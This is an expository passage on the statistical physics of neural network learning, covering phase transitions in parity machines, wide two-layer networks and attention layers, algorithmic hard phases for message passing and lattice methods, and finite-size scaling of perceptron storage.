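The output of a parity machine is the product of its hidden units' signs, so it is +1 if an even number of units output −1, and −1 if an odd number do. In the version Kinzel describes, each of the $K$ units has its own share of the inputs, so swapping the weights of two units generally changes the machine's outputs. But flipping the sign of every weight in any two units leaves all outputs the same.

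For student and teacher machines of the same design, with a common overlap $R$ between matching units, the error is

$$\varepsilon_g=\frac12\left[1-\left(\frac{2}{\pi}\arcsin R\right)^{K}\right].$$

The gain from a small overlap is therefore proportional to $R^K$. With three units, an overlap of 0.1 for each unit lowers the error by only about 0.013 percentage points. A student that matches two of the three units perfectly but has no overlap with the third is still right only half the time.

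In the limit of strong noise, the condition for a threshold follows from comparing the free energy at $R$ with that at zero. With continuous weights, the two are equal when $(\alpha/T)\left(\tfrac{2}{\pi}\arcsin R\right)^K=-\ln(1-R^2)$. The smallest $\alpha/T$ that satisfies this equation marks the transition:

| Hidden units | $\alpha/T$ at the transition | Overlap just above it | Error just below | Error just above |
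|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | no transition | – | – | – |
| 2 | 2.47 | grows from 0 | 50% | falls continuously from 50% |
| 3 | 4.55 | 0.93 | 50% | 28% |
| 4 | 5.57 | 0.98 | 50% | 22% |

Just above the transition, the machine's remaining error is large compared with that of its units. With three units, each matches its counterpart on 88 per cent of new cases, but a single mismatch reverses the machine's output, so the machine is wrong on 28 per cent.

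Opper (1994), in *Learning and Generalization in a Two-Layer Neural Network*, studied the parity machine to test a measure from computer science called the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, the largest number of inputs that a type of network can label in every possible way. Adding hidden units while keeping the total number of weights fixed raises the VC dimension without limit. Opper found that the parity machine cannot generalize below a critical number of examples, and that this number grows with the VC dimension.

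Kinzel stresses how odd the state below the threshold is. The student fits every training example, even though the number of examples is proportional to the number of weights. But it is wrong on half of all new cases. The machine is so flexible that a vast number of weight settings reproduce the training labels, and nearly all of them are unrelated to the teacher. Zero training error is therefore not evidence that the student's weights overlap with the teacher's.

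At the critical data ratio, the student suddenly starts to generalize, and its error then decays as $1/\alpha$ regardless of the number of hidden units. Opper's results therefore show that the VC dimension tracks where generalization begins but not how fast the error falls afterwards.

### Finding a direction in unlabelled data

Sign symmetry also occurs when no teacher supplies labels. Suppose data points form two overlapping clouds in $N$ dimensions. Their distribution has two peaks along the direction through the clouds' centres, and follows a single bell curve along any perpendicular direction. The learner tries to find the direction through the centres without knowing which cloud each point came from. Principal component analysis, a standard statistical method, picks the direction along which the data vary most.

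In 1993 Biehl and Mietzner calculated how well this works in the thermodynamic limit, with the number of points proportional to the number of dimensions. The order parameter is again an overlap $R$, this time between the direction found and the true one. According to Kinzel, the overlap is zero below a critical number of points and grows continuously above it, as a magnet's magnetization does when it cools below its critical temperature. Biehl and Mietzner's simulations with $N=1000$ followed the same curve, but with the corner at the critical number rounded off.

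The resemblance to a magnet comes from the symmetry. Variance is the same along a direction and its opposite, so overlaps of $R$ and $-R$ give the same gain, and the gain from a small overlap starts at $R^2$. Sampling noise causes the delay. Suppose that each centre lies one standard deviation from the midpoint. The true variance is then 2 along the special direction and 1 along every direction perpendicular to it. But with half as many points as dimensions, noise alone produces a direction along which the sampled variance is about 5.8. That direction changes from sample to sample and is unrelated to the clouds.

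The threshold in this example is one point per dimension. Above it, the standard formula for the overlap is $R=\sqrt{(\alpha-1)/(\alpha+1)}$, where $\alpha$ is the number of points per dimension. Suppose the learner projects new points onto the direction it has found and sorts them by which side of the midpoint they fall on. Below the threshold, it does no better than chance. It missorts about 28 per cent of points at $\alpha=2$ and about 18 per cent at $\alpha=10$. An error rate of 16 per cent is unavoidable because the clouds themselves overlap.

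Halving the distance between the clouds multiplies the critical number of points by 16. The threshold remains even if the learner knows the shape of the clouds in advance. Kinzel also describes a learner that knows the data come from two bell-shaped clouds but has to assume a distance between them. The critical number of points grows without limit as the assumed distance shrinks, so overestimating the distance is safer than underestimating it.

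### Wide two-layer networks

The committee and parity machines of the 1990s had either very few hidden units or units of a special type. Modern networks have many hidden units, each of which passes the weighted sum of its inputs through a smooth or piecewise linear activation function. Barbier, Camilli and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal generalisation and learning transition in extensive-width shallow neural networks near interpolation*, developed a theory for networks closer to modern ones.

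The teacher has $d$ inputs and $k$ hidden units. It multiplies the input vector $\mathbf{x}$ by a matrix of weights $\mathbf{W}$, applies the activation $\sigma$ to each hidden unit, and adds up the results using output weights $\mathbf{v}$:

$$y=\frac{1}{\sqrt{k}}\,\mathbf{v}^{\top}\sigma\!\left(\frac{\mathbf{W}\mathbf{x}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)+\text{noise}.$$

The inputs are independent random numbers drawn from a bell curve. In the thermodynamic limit, the number of hidden units grows in proportion to $d$, and the number of examples $n$ grows in proportion to $d^2$, as does the number of weights. The data ratio is $\alpha=n/d^2$. The student has the same design as the teacher and is given the distribution that the teacher's weights were drawn from. It averages the predictions of all possible weight settings, weighting each by its probability given the data. This is called Bayes-optimal learning,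 and no other method has a lower average error.

#### Two ways of learning the same function

The theory splits the activation into linear, quadratic and higher-order parts, using an expansion in Hermite polynomials, which are uncorrelated with one another for normally distributed inputs. A network with 150 inputs and 75 hidden units has 11,250 weights in $\mathbf{W}$. The linear part of its output depends on only 150 combinations of these weights, which tens of thousands of examples determine almost perfectly. The quadratic part depends on a matrix with 11,325 independent entries, which the same examples determine only roughly. The cubic part has 573,800 coefficients, far too many to estimate one by one. But they are all functions of the 11,250 weights, so a student network that recovered the weights would also have the cubic part and all higher-order parts.

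At low data ratios, the student is in what Barbier and colleagues call the universal phase. It learns the linear and quadratic combinations, but its individual hidden units have no overlap with those of the teacher, and it cannot distinguish the higher-order parts from noise. The error decreases slowly and is the same whether the teacher's weights are +1 and −1 or come from a bell curve, because only the weights' mean and variance matter.

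In the specialization phase, the student's hidden units line up with the teacher's. The higher-order parts become informative, and the error falls faster and now depends on how the weights were drawn. The order parameter, the average overlap $Q$ between matching hidden units, is zero in the universal phase and jumps to a positive value at the transition.

Barbier and colleagues locate the threshold by computing the free entropy of each phase, which is the free energy with its sign reversed, so the phase with the larger value dominates. The threshold $\alpha_{\rm sp}$ is the smallest data ratio at which the specialized solution's free entropy is at least as large as the universal solution's. Comparing two valleys in the same way gives the jump for two-valued weights.

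One example is ReLU, a common activation that leaves positive values unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. With normally distributed weights, half as many hidden units as inputs, and noise of variance 0.1, the threshold is at $\alpha\approx5.54$. For the network with 150 inputs, that is about 125,000 examples, or 11 per weight.

#### Which activations and weights produce the transition

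If the activation is purely quadratic and the weights are drawn from a bell curve, the transition never happens. When the output weights are equal, the output depends on $\mathbf{W}$ only through the product $\mathbf{W}^{\top}\mathbf{W}$. A rotation that mixes the hidden units leaves this product unchanged. The rotated weights are also exactly as probable as the originals, so no amount of data is enough to distinguish the two. If every weight must be +1 or −1, a rotation generally produces other values, which are not allowed. Barbier and colleagues accordingly find that a quadratic activation gives a transition if the weights are discrete.

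If the activation has parts beyond the quadratic, the transition also occurs for bell-curve weights. An overlap $Q$ between hidden units contributes to the higher-order parts of the prediction through $Q^3$, $Q^4$ and so on. An odd activation, one that changes sign with its input, has no quadratic part, so the gain from a small overlap starts at $Q^3$, while the loss of entropy starts at $Q^2$. The loss is larger when $Q$ is small enough, so the overlap has to jump, as in the parity machine with three units. The same holds for the large committee machine with shared inputs, because the sign function is odd and the average direction of the units accounts for its linear part.

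For an odd activation, Barbier and colleagues observe that the error stays constant throughout the universal phase and drops suddenly at the threshold. The student has the linear part from the start and learns nothing more until it specializes. For $\sigma(x)=\tanh(2x)$, the linear part accounts for about 84 per cent of the variance of the teacher's output, so the error stays at the remaining 16 per cent. A purely cubic activation has no linear part, so before the threshold the student predicts no better than by always answering with the average.

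#### What is proved

The theory relies on the replica method and several further assumptions. The main one, according to Barbier and colleagues, is that the teacher and several students drawn at random from those compatible with the data give jointly Gaussian outputs on the same new input. They say they cannot prove this, but justify it by the match with simulations. They also drop small entries from the table of overlaps between hidden units, and replace the distribution of the matrix behind the quadratic part with a simpler one that differs between the two phases. They call the result an effective theory that approximates the optimal error.

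Some parts of the argument are better supported. Other work has proved, for broad classes of Bayes-optimal problems, that all pairs of replicas are equally similar. There is also a rigorous treatment of the quadratic activation with Gaussian weights. The simulations, mostly with 150 inputs, agree well with the predicted curves in both phases, apart from small deviations near the transition for some activations. However, many runs had to start close to the teacher's weights to reach the specialized phase, so they confirm that the phase exists but not that training reaches it.

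### Deeper networks

In *Statistical physics of deep learning*, Barbier, Camilli and colleagues (2025) extended the calculation to several hidden layers and described both phases with a single formula. Each layer has its own overlaps between student and teacher.

With two hidden layers and an odd activation, the layers can specialize at different data ratios. The layer next to the input needs fewer examples, so specialization spreads from the input towards the output as the data increase. In an intermediate form of learning, the student can learn part of the product of the two weight matrices, which connects the input directly to the second layer, without recovering either matrix. The product therefore needs its own order parameter. Within any layer, the units with the strongest influence on the output can specialize before the others.

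For three or more hidden layers, Barbier and colleagues restrict themselves to activations without linear or quadratic parts. All layers then specialize at the same data ratio. The formula shows why. If $g(x)$ is the function that collects the cubic and higher parts, then for three layers with equal output weights the agreement between student and teacher outputs is

$$g\big(Q_3\,g(Q_2\,g(Q_1))\big).$$

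Since $g(0)=0$, a zero overlap in any one layer makes the expression zero. Recovering two of the three layers would bring no gain, just as knowing two of three units is useless in a parity machine. The restriction on the activation excludes standard activations, which have a linear part. Barbier and colleagues imposed it to keep the number of order parameters manageable, and they expect the method to work without it.

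They conjecture that the theory for one hidden layer is exact when the activation has no quadratic part, and they have a partial proof for a special case. Under the same restriction, they are confident that the formula for many layers is exact. They don't know whether the results are exact when the activation has a quadratic part. For a purely quadratic activation, there is a rigorous proof that the student never specializes. Yet when there are fewer hidden units than inputs, solving the new formula numerically appears to give a specialized state. The free entropies differ by at most 1 per cent, so the discrepancy may come from numerical error.

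### From position to meaning in an attention layer

Language models consist largely of attention layers. Each layer replaces every token in a sequence (a word or piece of a word, represented by a list of numbers) with a weighted average of all the tokens in the sequence. The weights can depend on the tokens' positions (positional attention) or on their content (semantic attention).

Cui, Behrens and colleagues (2024), in *A Phase Transition between Positional and Semantic Learning in a Solvable Model*, analysed a layer small enough to solve. Each sentence has two tokens, which are random vectors of $d$ numbers. The teacher mixes the tokens using a semantic rule with strength $1-\omega$ and a fixed positional rule with strength $\omega$. The student has one vector of $d$ trainable weights, and a fixed vector added to each of its input tokens marks the token's position. The data ratio $\alpha$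 is the number of sentences divided by $d$, and the two numbers go to infinity together.

The two order parameters are $\theta$, the overlap between the student's weights and those in the teacher's semantic rule, and $m$, the overlap between the student's weights and the vector that marks position. Cui and colleagues found two minima of the training loss, one where the student's attention draws on position ($m > 0$, $\theta = 0$) and one where it is semantic ($\theta > 0$, $m = 0$). The semantic minimum becomes the lower of the two when the data ratio exceeds a critical value. Both order parameters therefore jump at this threshold, as at a first-order transition, and the error on new sentences drops noticeably. The switch requires more data when the teacher's rule is more positional.

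Unlike a parity machine, the student has already learned something useful before this threshold, at which it changes how it solves the task. To test how much the new method improves performance, Cui and colleagues compared the attention layer with a linear layer that can use only position. In the main example, with $\omega=0.3$, the linear layer does better below the threshold. The attention layer overtakes it only at some data ratio at or above the switch to semantic attention.

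Simulations with $d=1000$ agree well with the theory, and the agreement improves as $d$ grows from 10 to 500. The derivation assumes that a certain iterative algorithm converges, which Cui and colleagues believe can be proved but have not proved. They also searched for other solutions with a lower training loss and found none, but did not prove that none exists. The theory predicts which minimum is lower, but not which one training reaches. In the simulations, training started close to one minimum or the other. When it started from random points, it could end in either minimum or get stuck elsewhere.

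### Problems that improve smoothly

The smooth cases so far are the perceptron with continuous weights and the large committee whose members have separate inputs and continuous weights. Two-valued weights can also give a smooth curve. An example is a table with $N$ cells, each holding the answer +1 or −1. Every input belongs to one cell, all cells are equally likely, and the student fills in the cells it has seen and guesses the rest. After $\alpha N$ examples, a fraction $e^{-\alpha}$ of the cells is still unseen, so the error is $\tfrac12e^{-\alpha}$. It falls without a threshold, from 18 per cent at one example per cell to 7 per cent at two and 0.3 per cent at five. Each entry in the table affects only its own share of the inputs, whereas every weight in a perceptron affects every input, so a few wrong weights cause disproportionately many errors.

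The learning-curve bounds of Haussler and colleagues cover both cases. They follow from the count of surviving students in the previous section. The bound is the largest error $\varepsilon$ at which the entropy per weight still exceeds the elimination rate, $-\alpha\ln(1-\varepsilon)$. As $\alpha$ increases, this rate rises more steeply with $\varepsilon$, and the error at which the two curves cross moves towards zero.

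How it moves depends on the shape of the entropy curve near zero error. For small $\varepsilon$, the elimination rate is close to the line $\alpha\varepsilon$. Four cases illustrate how the curve's shape matters.

- If the entropy is proportional to $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$, the bound falls as $1/\alpha^2$, so ten times the data reduces it a hundredfold.
- For the table the entropy is about $\varepsilon\ln(1/\varepsilon)$, and the bound falls exponentially. At five examples per cell it is 1.8 per cent, several times the actual average of 0.3 per cent.
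- For the perceptron with two-valued weights the entropy is roughly proportional to $\varepsilon^2\ln(1/\varepsilon)$, which close to zero always lies below the straight line, so the crossing point has to jump.
- If the entropy curve has several bulges, the crossing point can jump more than once.

The VC dimension is a single number, so it cannot distinguish these shapes. Haussler and colleagues say their bounds are in many cases much tighter than those based on the VC dimension, and closer to the true form of learning curves, including phase transitions and power laws. But their bounds require knowing how the inputs are distributed, because the number of students with a given error depends on that distribution. They also limit the theory to finite sets of students. This covers discrete weights, but the theory would need to be extended to cover a parity machine with continuous weights or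 the wide networks of 2025.

### Conditions common to the solved cases

Opper and Kinzel (1996) note that the learning curve depends on the structure of the student, the teacher and the examples, and on the learning algorithm. In all the solved cases, the theorist chooses these. The inputs are random numbers, a known formula generates the labels or data, and the student's design suits that formula.

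Some of the cases relax one condition at a time. The committee of three is larger than the single perceptron it learns from. The attention layer still has a transition even though it cannot exactly reproduce a mixed positional and semantic rule. Barbier and colleagues extend their theory to correlated inputs and test it on images of handwritten digits. But calculating an overlap requires the teacher's weights, which don't exist for a collection of photographs or web pages.

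## When the data suffice, does training find the solution?

A perceptron with weights of +1 and −1 needs about 1.249 examples per weight before the teacher is the only student consistent with the data. That student can still be hard to find, because a network with 1,000 weights has about $10^{301}$ possible students, far too many to check one by one. The equilibrium theory leaves out this difficulty because it assumes that training runs as long as necessary.

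In practice, learning the rule depends on having an efficient algorithm, meaning one whose running time grows as a power of the network's size rather than exponentially. In the 2017 work that proved the replica formula, Barbier and colleagues also calculated how well message passing, the best efficient algorithm they knew of, performs on the same problem. It finds the teacher only above about 1.493 examples per weight. Between 1.249 and 1.493, an interval they call the hard phase, the examples determine the rule, but message passing still makes errors that an exhaustive search would avoid.

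### How message passing works and where it stops

For each weight, message passing keeps an estimate between −1 and +1 and a measure of how uncertain that estimate is. It repeats four steps.

1. For each example, predict the weighted sum from the current estimates. Subtract a correction for the example's own influence on those estimates in the previous round, so that no example counts as evidence for itself.
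2. Compare the prediction with the label, and calculate how far the sum should shift to agree with it.
3. For each weight, add up the shifts from all the examples.
4. Combine the total with the prior knowledge that the weight is either +1 or −1. This gives a new estimate and a new uncertainty.

Like the student in the theory, the algorithm has the advantage of starting with the form of the teacher's rule and the distribution of the teacher's weights.

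Physicists use message passing as a reference because they can predict its course exactly. In the thermodynamic limit, the overlap with the teacher after each round depends only on the overlap after the previous round. The process can come to rest at the overlaps where the free energy curve is flat, such as the bottoms of its valleys.

The gap between the thresholds arises because message passing starts at an overlap of zero and improves only until it reaches the first valley. At 1.4 examples per weight, the deepest valley is at the teacher, but a shallower one remains at a lower overlap. The algorithm gets stuck there, with about 15 per cent of new cases wrong. Solving the equations of Barbier and colleagues gives an error of about 19 per cent at 1.249 examples per weight and about 11 per cent just below 1.493. Above 1.493, the shallower valley disappears and the error falls to zero. Under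 strong noise, a metastable state delays the jump to perfect learning in the same way.

Other algorithms may need still more data. Barbier and colleagues cite an older argument that metastable states exist up to at least 1.628 examples per weight, and that methods which sample the weights at random will not reach perfect generalization below that ratio. They also tried hand-tuned logistic regression, which did not generalize perfectly anywhere near 1.493 examples per weight.

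The perceptron with continuous weights, some of them zero, has no such gap. Its error falls smoothly. Message passing reaches the optimal error at every data ratio, and logistic regression comes very close. In these models, a hard phase accompanies a first-order transition.

### Rules that hide their direction

Symmetry makes the search harder. The "symmetric door" rule outputs +1 if the weighted sum is further from zero than a fixed distance $K$, and −1 otherwise. Reversing the sign of every weight leaves every output unchanged. An overlap of zero is therefore a possible fixed point, as with the parity machine, and message passing must escape it to learn anything.

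Barbier and colleagues set $K\approx0.6745$, which makes the two answers equally common. The table compares this rule with the ordinary perceptron and with a teacher that outputs the absolute value of the weighted sum. All values are in examples per weight.

| Teacher | Examples determine the weights | Message passing beats guessing | Message passing finds the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights ±1, sign of the sum | 1.249 | from the start | 1.493 |
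| Weights ±1, symmetric door | 1 | 1.36 | 1.566 |
| Bell-curve weights, size of the sum only | 1 | 0.5 | 1.128 |

For the symmetric door, any method needs at least one example per weight to find the solution. But between 1 and 1.36 examples per weight, message passing does no better than random guessing.

Barbier and colleagues also used the Keras software package to train a standard neural network with two hidden layers on the symmetric door. Two hidden units are enough in principle to represent the rule, but the network learned it only approximately, and needed considerably more examples and many more iterations than message passing. The optimizers were not the only difference, because the network had to discover the form of the rule, which message passing was given.

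The gap can be much wider than in the table. Suppose the teacher outputs only the absolute value of the sum, and only one weight in a hundred is nonzero. Then 0.01 measurements per weight are enough to determine the weights, apart from their overall sign, but message passing needs at least 0.5, or 50 times as many, to do better than a random guess.

If a teacher with many zero weights outputs the weighted sum of its inputs, or zero when that sum is negative, about half its outputs are exact sums and the rest show only that the sum was negative. Barbier and colleagues found that the negative cases reduce the number of examples message passing needs to recover the weights, but not the number needed to determine them in principle.

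### Two-layer networks in simulation

For the wide two-layer networks studied in 2025, theory predicts that the student jumps from the universal phase, where it learns only combinations of the teacher's weights, to specialization. Barbier and colleagues tested whether common algorithms produce this jump.

The first experiments used Monte Carlo sampling, which proposes random changes to the weights and accepts or rejects each one. The hidden units had weights of +1 and −1, and the output weights were either all equal or ±1. Above the threshold, sampling reached the specialized state only if it started close to the teacher's weights. From other starting points, it got stuck at a higher error than the theory predicts for the universal phase. A variant of message passing reached the universal phase's error at every data ratio, but its design prevents it from specializing.

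The next test used Adam, a widely used form of gradient descent that adjusts the step size for each weight. The hidden units were ReLUs with bell-curve weights, and the labels had very little noise. The data ratio was 5, about ten times the threshold for specialization here, so the data were sufficient. Excluding label noise, the error is about 0.012 in the universal phase and about 0.00001 in the specialized phase. Barbier and colleagues counted the updates Adam needed to get clearly below the universal error. For each number of inputs, they tried a range of batch sizes (the number of examples per update) and kept the fastest.

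When all output weights were equal, an exponential function of the number of inputs fitted the training time much better than a power law did. For the strictest error target, the misfit was 5.6 for the exponential and 32 for the power law. With output weights of ±1, the figures were 4.5 and 12. With output weights drawn from a bell curve, they were 2.7 and 0.55, so the power law fitted better, but the exponential fitted better for a less strict target. Barbier and colleagues call the evidence in this last case inconclusive. The pattern was the same with a second method, Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which uses gradients to guide its sampling.

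With equal or ±1 output weights, the test error stayed on a plateau near the universal level before it dropped, and the plateau was longer in larger networks. With bell-curve output weights, the error fell more smoothly. This may be because hidden units with larger output weights need less data to specialize, as Barbier, Camilli and colleagues (2025) found in *Statistical mechanics of extensive-width Bayesian neural networks near interpolation*. When the output weights vary continuously, a sequence of transitions replaces the single one.

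These fits cover a limited range of sizes, so they cannot prove that the time keeps growing exponentially. In the simulations, the teacher grows along with the student, but a larger language model can train on the same text as a smaller one, so its plateaus may not be longer.

### Is the gap fundamental?

A failure of message passing would matter less if another efficient algorithm succeeded. Whether one does is a formidable open question, according to Barbier and colleagues, who in 2017 were inclined to conjecture that no efficient algorithm does better than message passing in the hard phase.

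Such a conjecture is difficult to prove because the usual assumptions of complexity theory concern worst-case inputs, while the inputs here are random. Zadik, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Lattice-Based Methods Surpass Sum-of-Squares in Clustering*, explain that researchers instead show that restricted classes of algorithms fail, such as message passing and methods that compute low-degree polynomials of the data. For a surprisingly wide range of problems, the best known efficient algorithm belongs to one of these classes, so their failure has been a good guide to where the hard phase lies.

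In one exception, the teacher's label indicates whether an unknown subset of the input bits contains an odd number of ones. Several of the restricted classes fail on this problem, but Gaussian elimination solves it quickly because each noiseless example is a linear equation modulo 2.

#### Lattice methods

For years, elimination was the only known way around these barriers. Another method now needs fewer measurements than message passing on the third problem in the table, where the teacher outputs the absolute value of the sum. *On the Cryptographic Hardness of Learning Single Periodic Neurons* (Song, Zadik and Bruna, 2021) gives an algorithm that recovers $d$ weights from $d+1$ noiseless measurements. A very similar earlier algorithm did the same. For 1,000 weights, this method needs 1,001 measurements, while message passing needs about 1,128.

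The method rests on a short piece of algebra. Any $d+1$ input vectors in $d$ dimensions satisfy a linear relation, $\sum_i c_i\mathbf{x}_i=0$, and the coefficients $c_i$ are easy to calculate. The weighted sums must satisfy the same relation. If $y_i$ is the reported size of a sum and $s_i$ its missing sign, then

$$\sum_i c_i\,y_i\,s_i=0,\qquad s_i=\pm1 .$$

The numbers $c_iy_i$ are known, and we need small whole numbers to multiply them by so that they add up to zero. The 1982 algorithm of Lenstra, Lenstra and Lovász finds these by searching for a short vector in a lattice, a regular grid of points in many dimensions. Once the signs are known, ordinary linear equations give the weights.

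Zadik and colleagues used the same lattice algorithm on a clustering problem. The points form two clouds around opposite centres, as in the earlier example, but each cloud is flat along the line through the centres. The variance is then the same in every direction, so principal component analysis cannot find that line. The best previous efficient method needed on the order of $d^2$ points, and results on restricted classes of algorithms had suggested that no efficient method could do better. The lattice algorithm needs $d+1$ points, which in 1,000 dimensions means 1,001 instead of roughly a million.

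#### What noise does to them

Lattice methods need nearly exact data, with exponentially small noise. With 1,001 measurements there are $2^{1001}$ ways to choose the signs, and the resulting sums lie so close together that a tiny error in the measurements makes many wrong choices look right. *Optimal Spectral Recovery of a Planted Vector in a Subspace* (2021) argues that the lattice results therefore do not undermine the case built on low-degree polynomials, since the conjecture that low-degree methods are optimal covers only problems with at least a constant amount of noise. Zadik and colleagues also regard low-degree barriers as meaningful but urge care in applying them to noiseless problems.

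Some gaps have much stronger support when there is noise. Song and colleagues studied a teacher whose output is a rapidly oscillating cosine of the weighted sum. With unlimited computing time, on the order of $d\log d$ examples are enough to learn it, even with a small constant amount of noise. But if an efficient algorithm could do even slightly better than guessing, with noise that shrinks only as a power of $1/d$, it would yield an efficient quantum algorithm for lattice problems on which modern cryptography relies. Unless that cryptography is insecure, this hard phase exists for every efficient algorithm.

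The perceptron with two-valued weights falls between these cases. Its labels are noiseless, so the usual defence of the barriers does not fully apply. But the lattice trick does not carry over directly, because it needs outputs with many exact digits and a perceptron's label is a single bit. Barbier and colleagues posed as an open question whether an efficient algorithm can find the teacher with between 1.249 and 1.493 examples per weight, and none of the lattice results settles it.

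### Isolated solutions and rare clusters

A related dispute concerns how the solutions are arranged. It began with a different task, in which there is no teacher and the network only has to store random labels, so any weights that reproduce the labels count as a solution. *Statistical mechanics of continual learning* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2023) gives the thresholds for both tasks. A perceptron with two-valued weights can store about 0.83 random labels per weight, and it jumps to perfect learning of a teacher's rule at about 1.245 examples per weight, in the paper's rounding.

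Physicists predicted long ago that the solutions to the storage problem are "frozen", meaning that one has to flip a fixed fraction of all the weights to get from a typical solution to any other. Gong and Li (2026), in *Strong freezing in binary perceptron models*, proved this for every number of labels per weight at which solutions exist. With $N$ weights, a solution fits on the order of $\sqrt{N}$ of its labels by only a small margin. Flipping a single weight slightly shifts every weighted sum, which gives each of these labels a fair chance of coming out wrong. The chance that they all stay correct falls exponentially with $\sqrt{N}$.

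A search that moves from one student to a slightly better one should have great difficulty finding an isolated point, and some physicists attributed the hardness of the problem to this isolation. Yet simple algorithms find solutions when the number of labels per weight is not too high. *Subdominant Dense Clusters Allow for Simple Learning and High Computational Performance* (2015) explained this by proposing that, besides the isolated solutions, there are rare regions packed with solutions where simple learning rules end up. *Learning may need only a few bits of synaptic precision* (2016) extended the picture to weights with more than two values.

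The 2026 theorem is compatible with these clusters because it allows a tiny fraction of solutions to have close neighbours. It also strengthens the explanation. Gong and Li combine it with another recent result to show that, for inputs drawn from a bell curve, an algorithm must find atypical solutions if it finds solutions reliably and its output changes little when the data change slightly. It is not yet known how far the clusters persist as the number of labels grows, or whether the algorithms fail exactly where the clusters disappear.

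For storage, counting typical solutions is therefore a poor guide to what training finds. The same is true for learning a rule, but above 1.249 examples per weight, training has no large cluster of other solutions to find, because the teacher is practically the only student that fits the examples. Below 1.249, many wrong students also fit, and the 2015 work claims that a student from a dense region may generalize better than a typical one.

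### Moving a jump without new data

Suppose an experimenter uses message passing to train a perceptron with two-valued weights on more and more examples, and the error drops to zero at 1.493 examples per weight. The position of that drop depends on the algorithm as well as the task. The data already determine the rule at 1.4 examples per weight, so a better algorithm, if one exists, would reach zero error with fewer examples, though never below 1.249 per weight, and a worse one would need more.

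At a fixed data ratio, the jump can instead appear during training, as it did with Adam. The test error stays on its plateau until the weights leave the metastable state, with no change in the training examples. This kind of escape is one proposed explanation for grokking, in which a network starts to answer new cases correctly long after it has memorized its training examples.

A jump observed in a large network may therefore mark the point where the data became sufficient or the point where the optimizer stopped getting stuck. The 2025 simulations distinguished these cases by starting some runs near the teacher. If training stays at the good solution from that start but cannot reach it from a random one, the obstacle is the search. A large network has no known teacher, but an experimenter can still change the optimizer while keeping the data and architecture fixed. If the jump moves, the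 data alone did not set its original position.

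## What becomes of a sharp transition in a network of finite size?

The thresholds calculated so far apply to infinitely large networks. In a finite network, the average learning curve has a steep stretch in place of the theoretical jump. Its steepness depends on the number of weights $N$, and for one simple network an exact formula gives it at every $N$.

### An exact example

The network is a perceptron with $N$ continuous weights that must store random labels of +1 or −1 for $p$ random input points. An infinitely large perceptron can almost always do this when there are fewer than two labels per weight, and almost never when there are more. Kinzel traces the formula behind this result to the mathematician Ludwig Schläfli, who published it in 1852. Thomas Cover derived it for perceptrons in 1965.

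The formula builds up one point at a time. Let $C(p,N)$ be the number of ways of labelling $p$ points that some perceptron can reproduce, and add one more point. Every old labelling extends to the new point in at least one way. It extends in both ways if a plane that separates the old points correctly can pass exactly through the new one, because a slight tilt then puts the point on either side. Forcing the plane through a given point uses up one free weight, so $C(p,N-1)$ labellings have this property, and

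$$C(p+1,N)=C(p,N)+C(p,N-1).$$

Dividing by the number of all possible labellings, $2^{p+1}$, gives the chance $P$ that a random labelling can be stored:

$$P(p+1,N)=\tfrac12P(p,N)+\tfrac12P(p,N-1).$$

This is the rule for tossing a fair coin. It is as if each label after the first either costs nothing or uses up one weight, with equal probability, and storage fails once all $N$ weights are gone. $P$ is therefore the chance that $p-1$ tosses give at most $N-1$ heads:

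$$P(p,N)=2^{1-p}\sum_{i=0}^{N-1}\binom{p-1}{i}.$$

With $p=2N$ there are $2N-1$ tosses, an odd number, so heads and tails are equally likely to be in the majority. The chance is then exactly 1/2 for every $N$. On either side of that point it depends strongly on size:

| Labels per weight | $N=10$ | $N=100$ | $N=1{,}000$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 | 0.85 | 0.999 | 1 to over 20 digits |
| 1.8 | 0.69 | 0.93 | 0.999999 |
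| 2.0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2.2 | 0.33 | 0.09 | 0.00001 |
| 2.4 | 0.20 | 0.005 | below $10^{-15}$ |

Kinzel gives an example far from the threshold, with 250 random points in 200 dimensions, or 1.25 labels per weight. The chance that no separating plane exists is about $4\times10^{-23}$, and Rosenblatt's original training rule found such a plane.

The width of the transition also follows from the coin. The number of heads in $p$ tosses typically differs from $p/2$ by about $\sqrt{p}/2$, so the outcome is in doubt only when $N$ lies within that distance of $p/2$. For large $N$, with $\alpha=p/N$,

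$$P\approx\Phi\!\left((2-\alpha)\sqrt{N/\alpha}\right),$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below $x$. The chance of storage falls from 90 to 10 per cent over a range of about $3.6/\sqrt N$ in $\alpha$. That is 0.36 for 100 weights and 0.036 for 10,000. Counted in labels the range widens, from 36 to about 360, but it narrows in proportion to the size of the network.

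In 1997 Nadler and Fink, in *Finite size scaling in neural networks*, used this example to introduce finite-size scaling to the study of storage. Instead of plotting the chance of storage against $\alpha$, they plotted it against

$$y=(\alpha-\alpha_c)\,N^{1/\nu},$$

where $\alpha_c$ is the threshold of the infinite network and the exponent $\nu$ measures how slowly the transition narrows. A width proportional to $1/\sqrt N$ means $\nu=2$. With that value and $\alpha_c=2$, the curves for different sizes collapse onto one. A network of 100 weights at $\alpha=1.8$, one of 400 at 1.9 and one of 10,000 at 1.98 all have $y=-2$, for example, and their chances of storage are 0.93, 0.93 and 0.92.

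The transition in a finite system can also occur at a slightly different place than in an infinite one. In *Finite Size Scaling of Perceptron*, Korutcheva and Tonchev located the steepest point of Cover's curve and found that its distance from 2 shrinks as $1/N$. In the exact formula this distance is a single label, so the shift is negligible compared with the width. They contrast this with a magnet whose external field changes direction, where the transition cannot shift because up and down are equivalent and the midpoint must stay at zero field.

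### Where the rounding comes from

Cover's curve is smooth only because it averages over many random labellings. If the labels arrive one at a time, the network can store all of them up to a certain label and fails from the next one on. This breaking point varies from one random sequence to another. The coin comparison gives it a mean of $2N$ and a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2N}$, which is about 14 labels for a network of 100 weights.

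At a first-order transition in equilibrium there is a different source, because a finite system can spend time in either of two valleys. Take the perceptron with two-valued weights under strong noise, whose valleys are equally deep at $\alpha/T\approx1.70$. Close to that point, the free energy of the imperfect state (divided by $T$) rises by 0.30 per weight for each unit of $\alpha/T$, since 0.30 is the error of the imperfect student. The perfect state is therefore more probable than the imperfect one by a factor of roughly

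$$e^{\,0.30\,N\,(\alpha/T-1.70)}.$$

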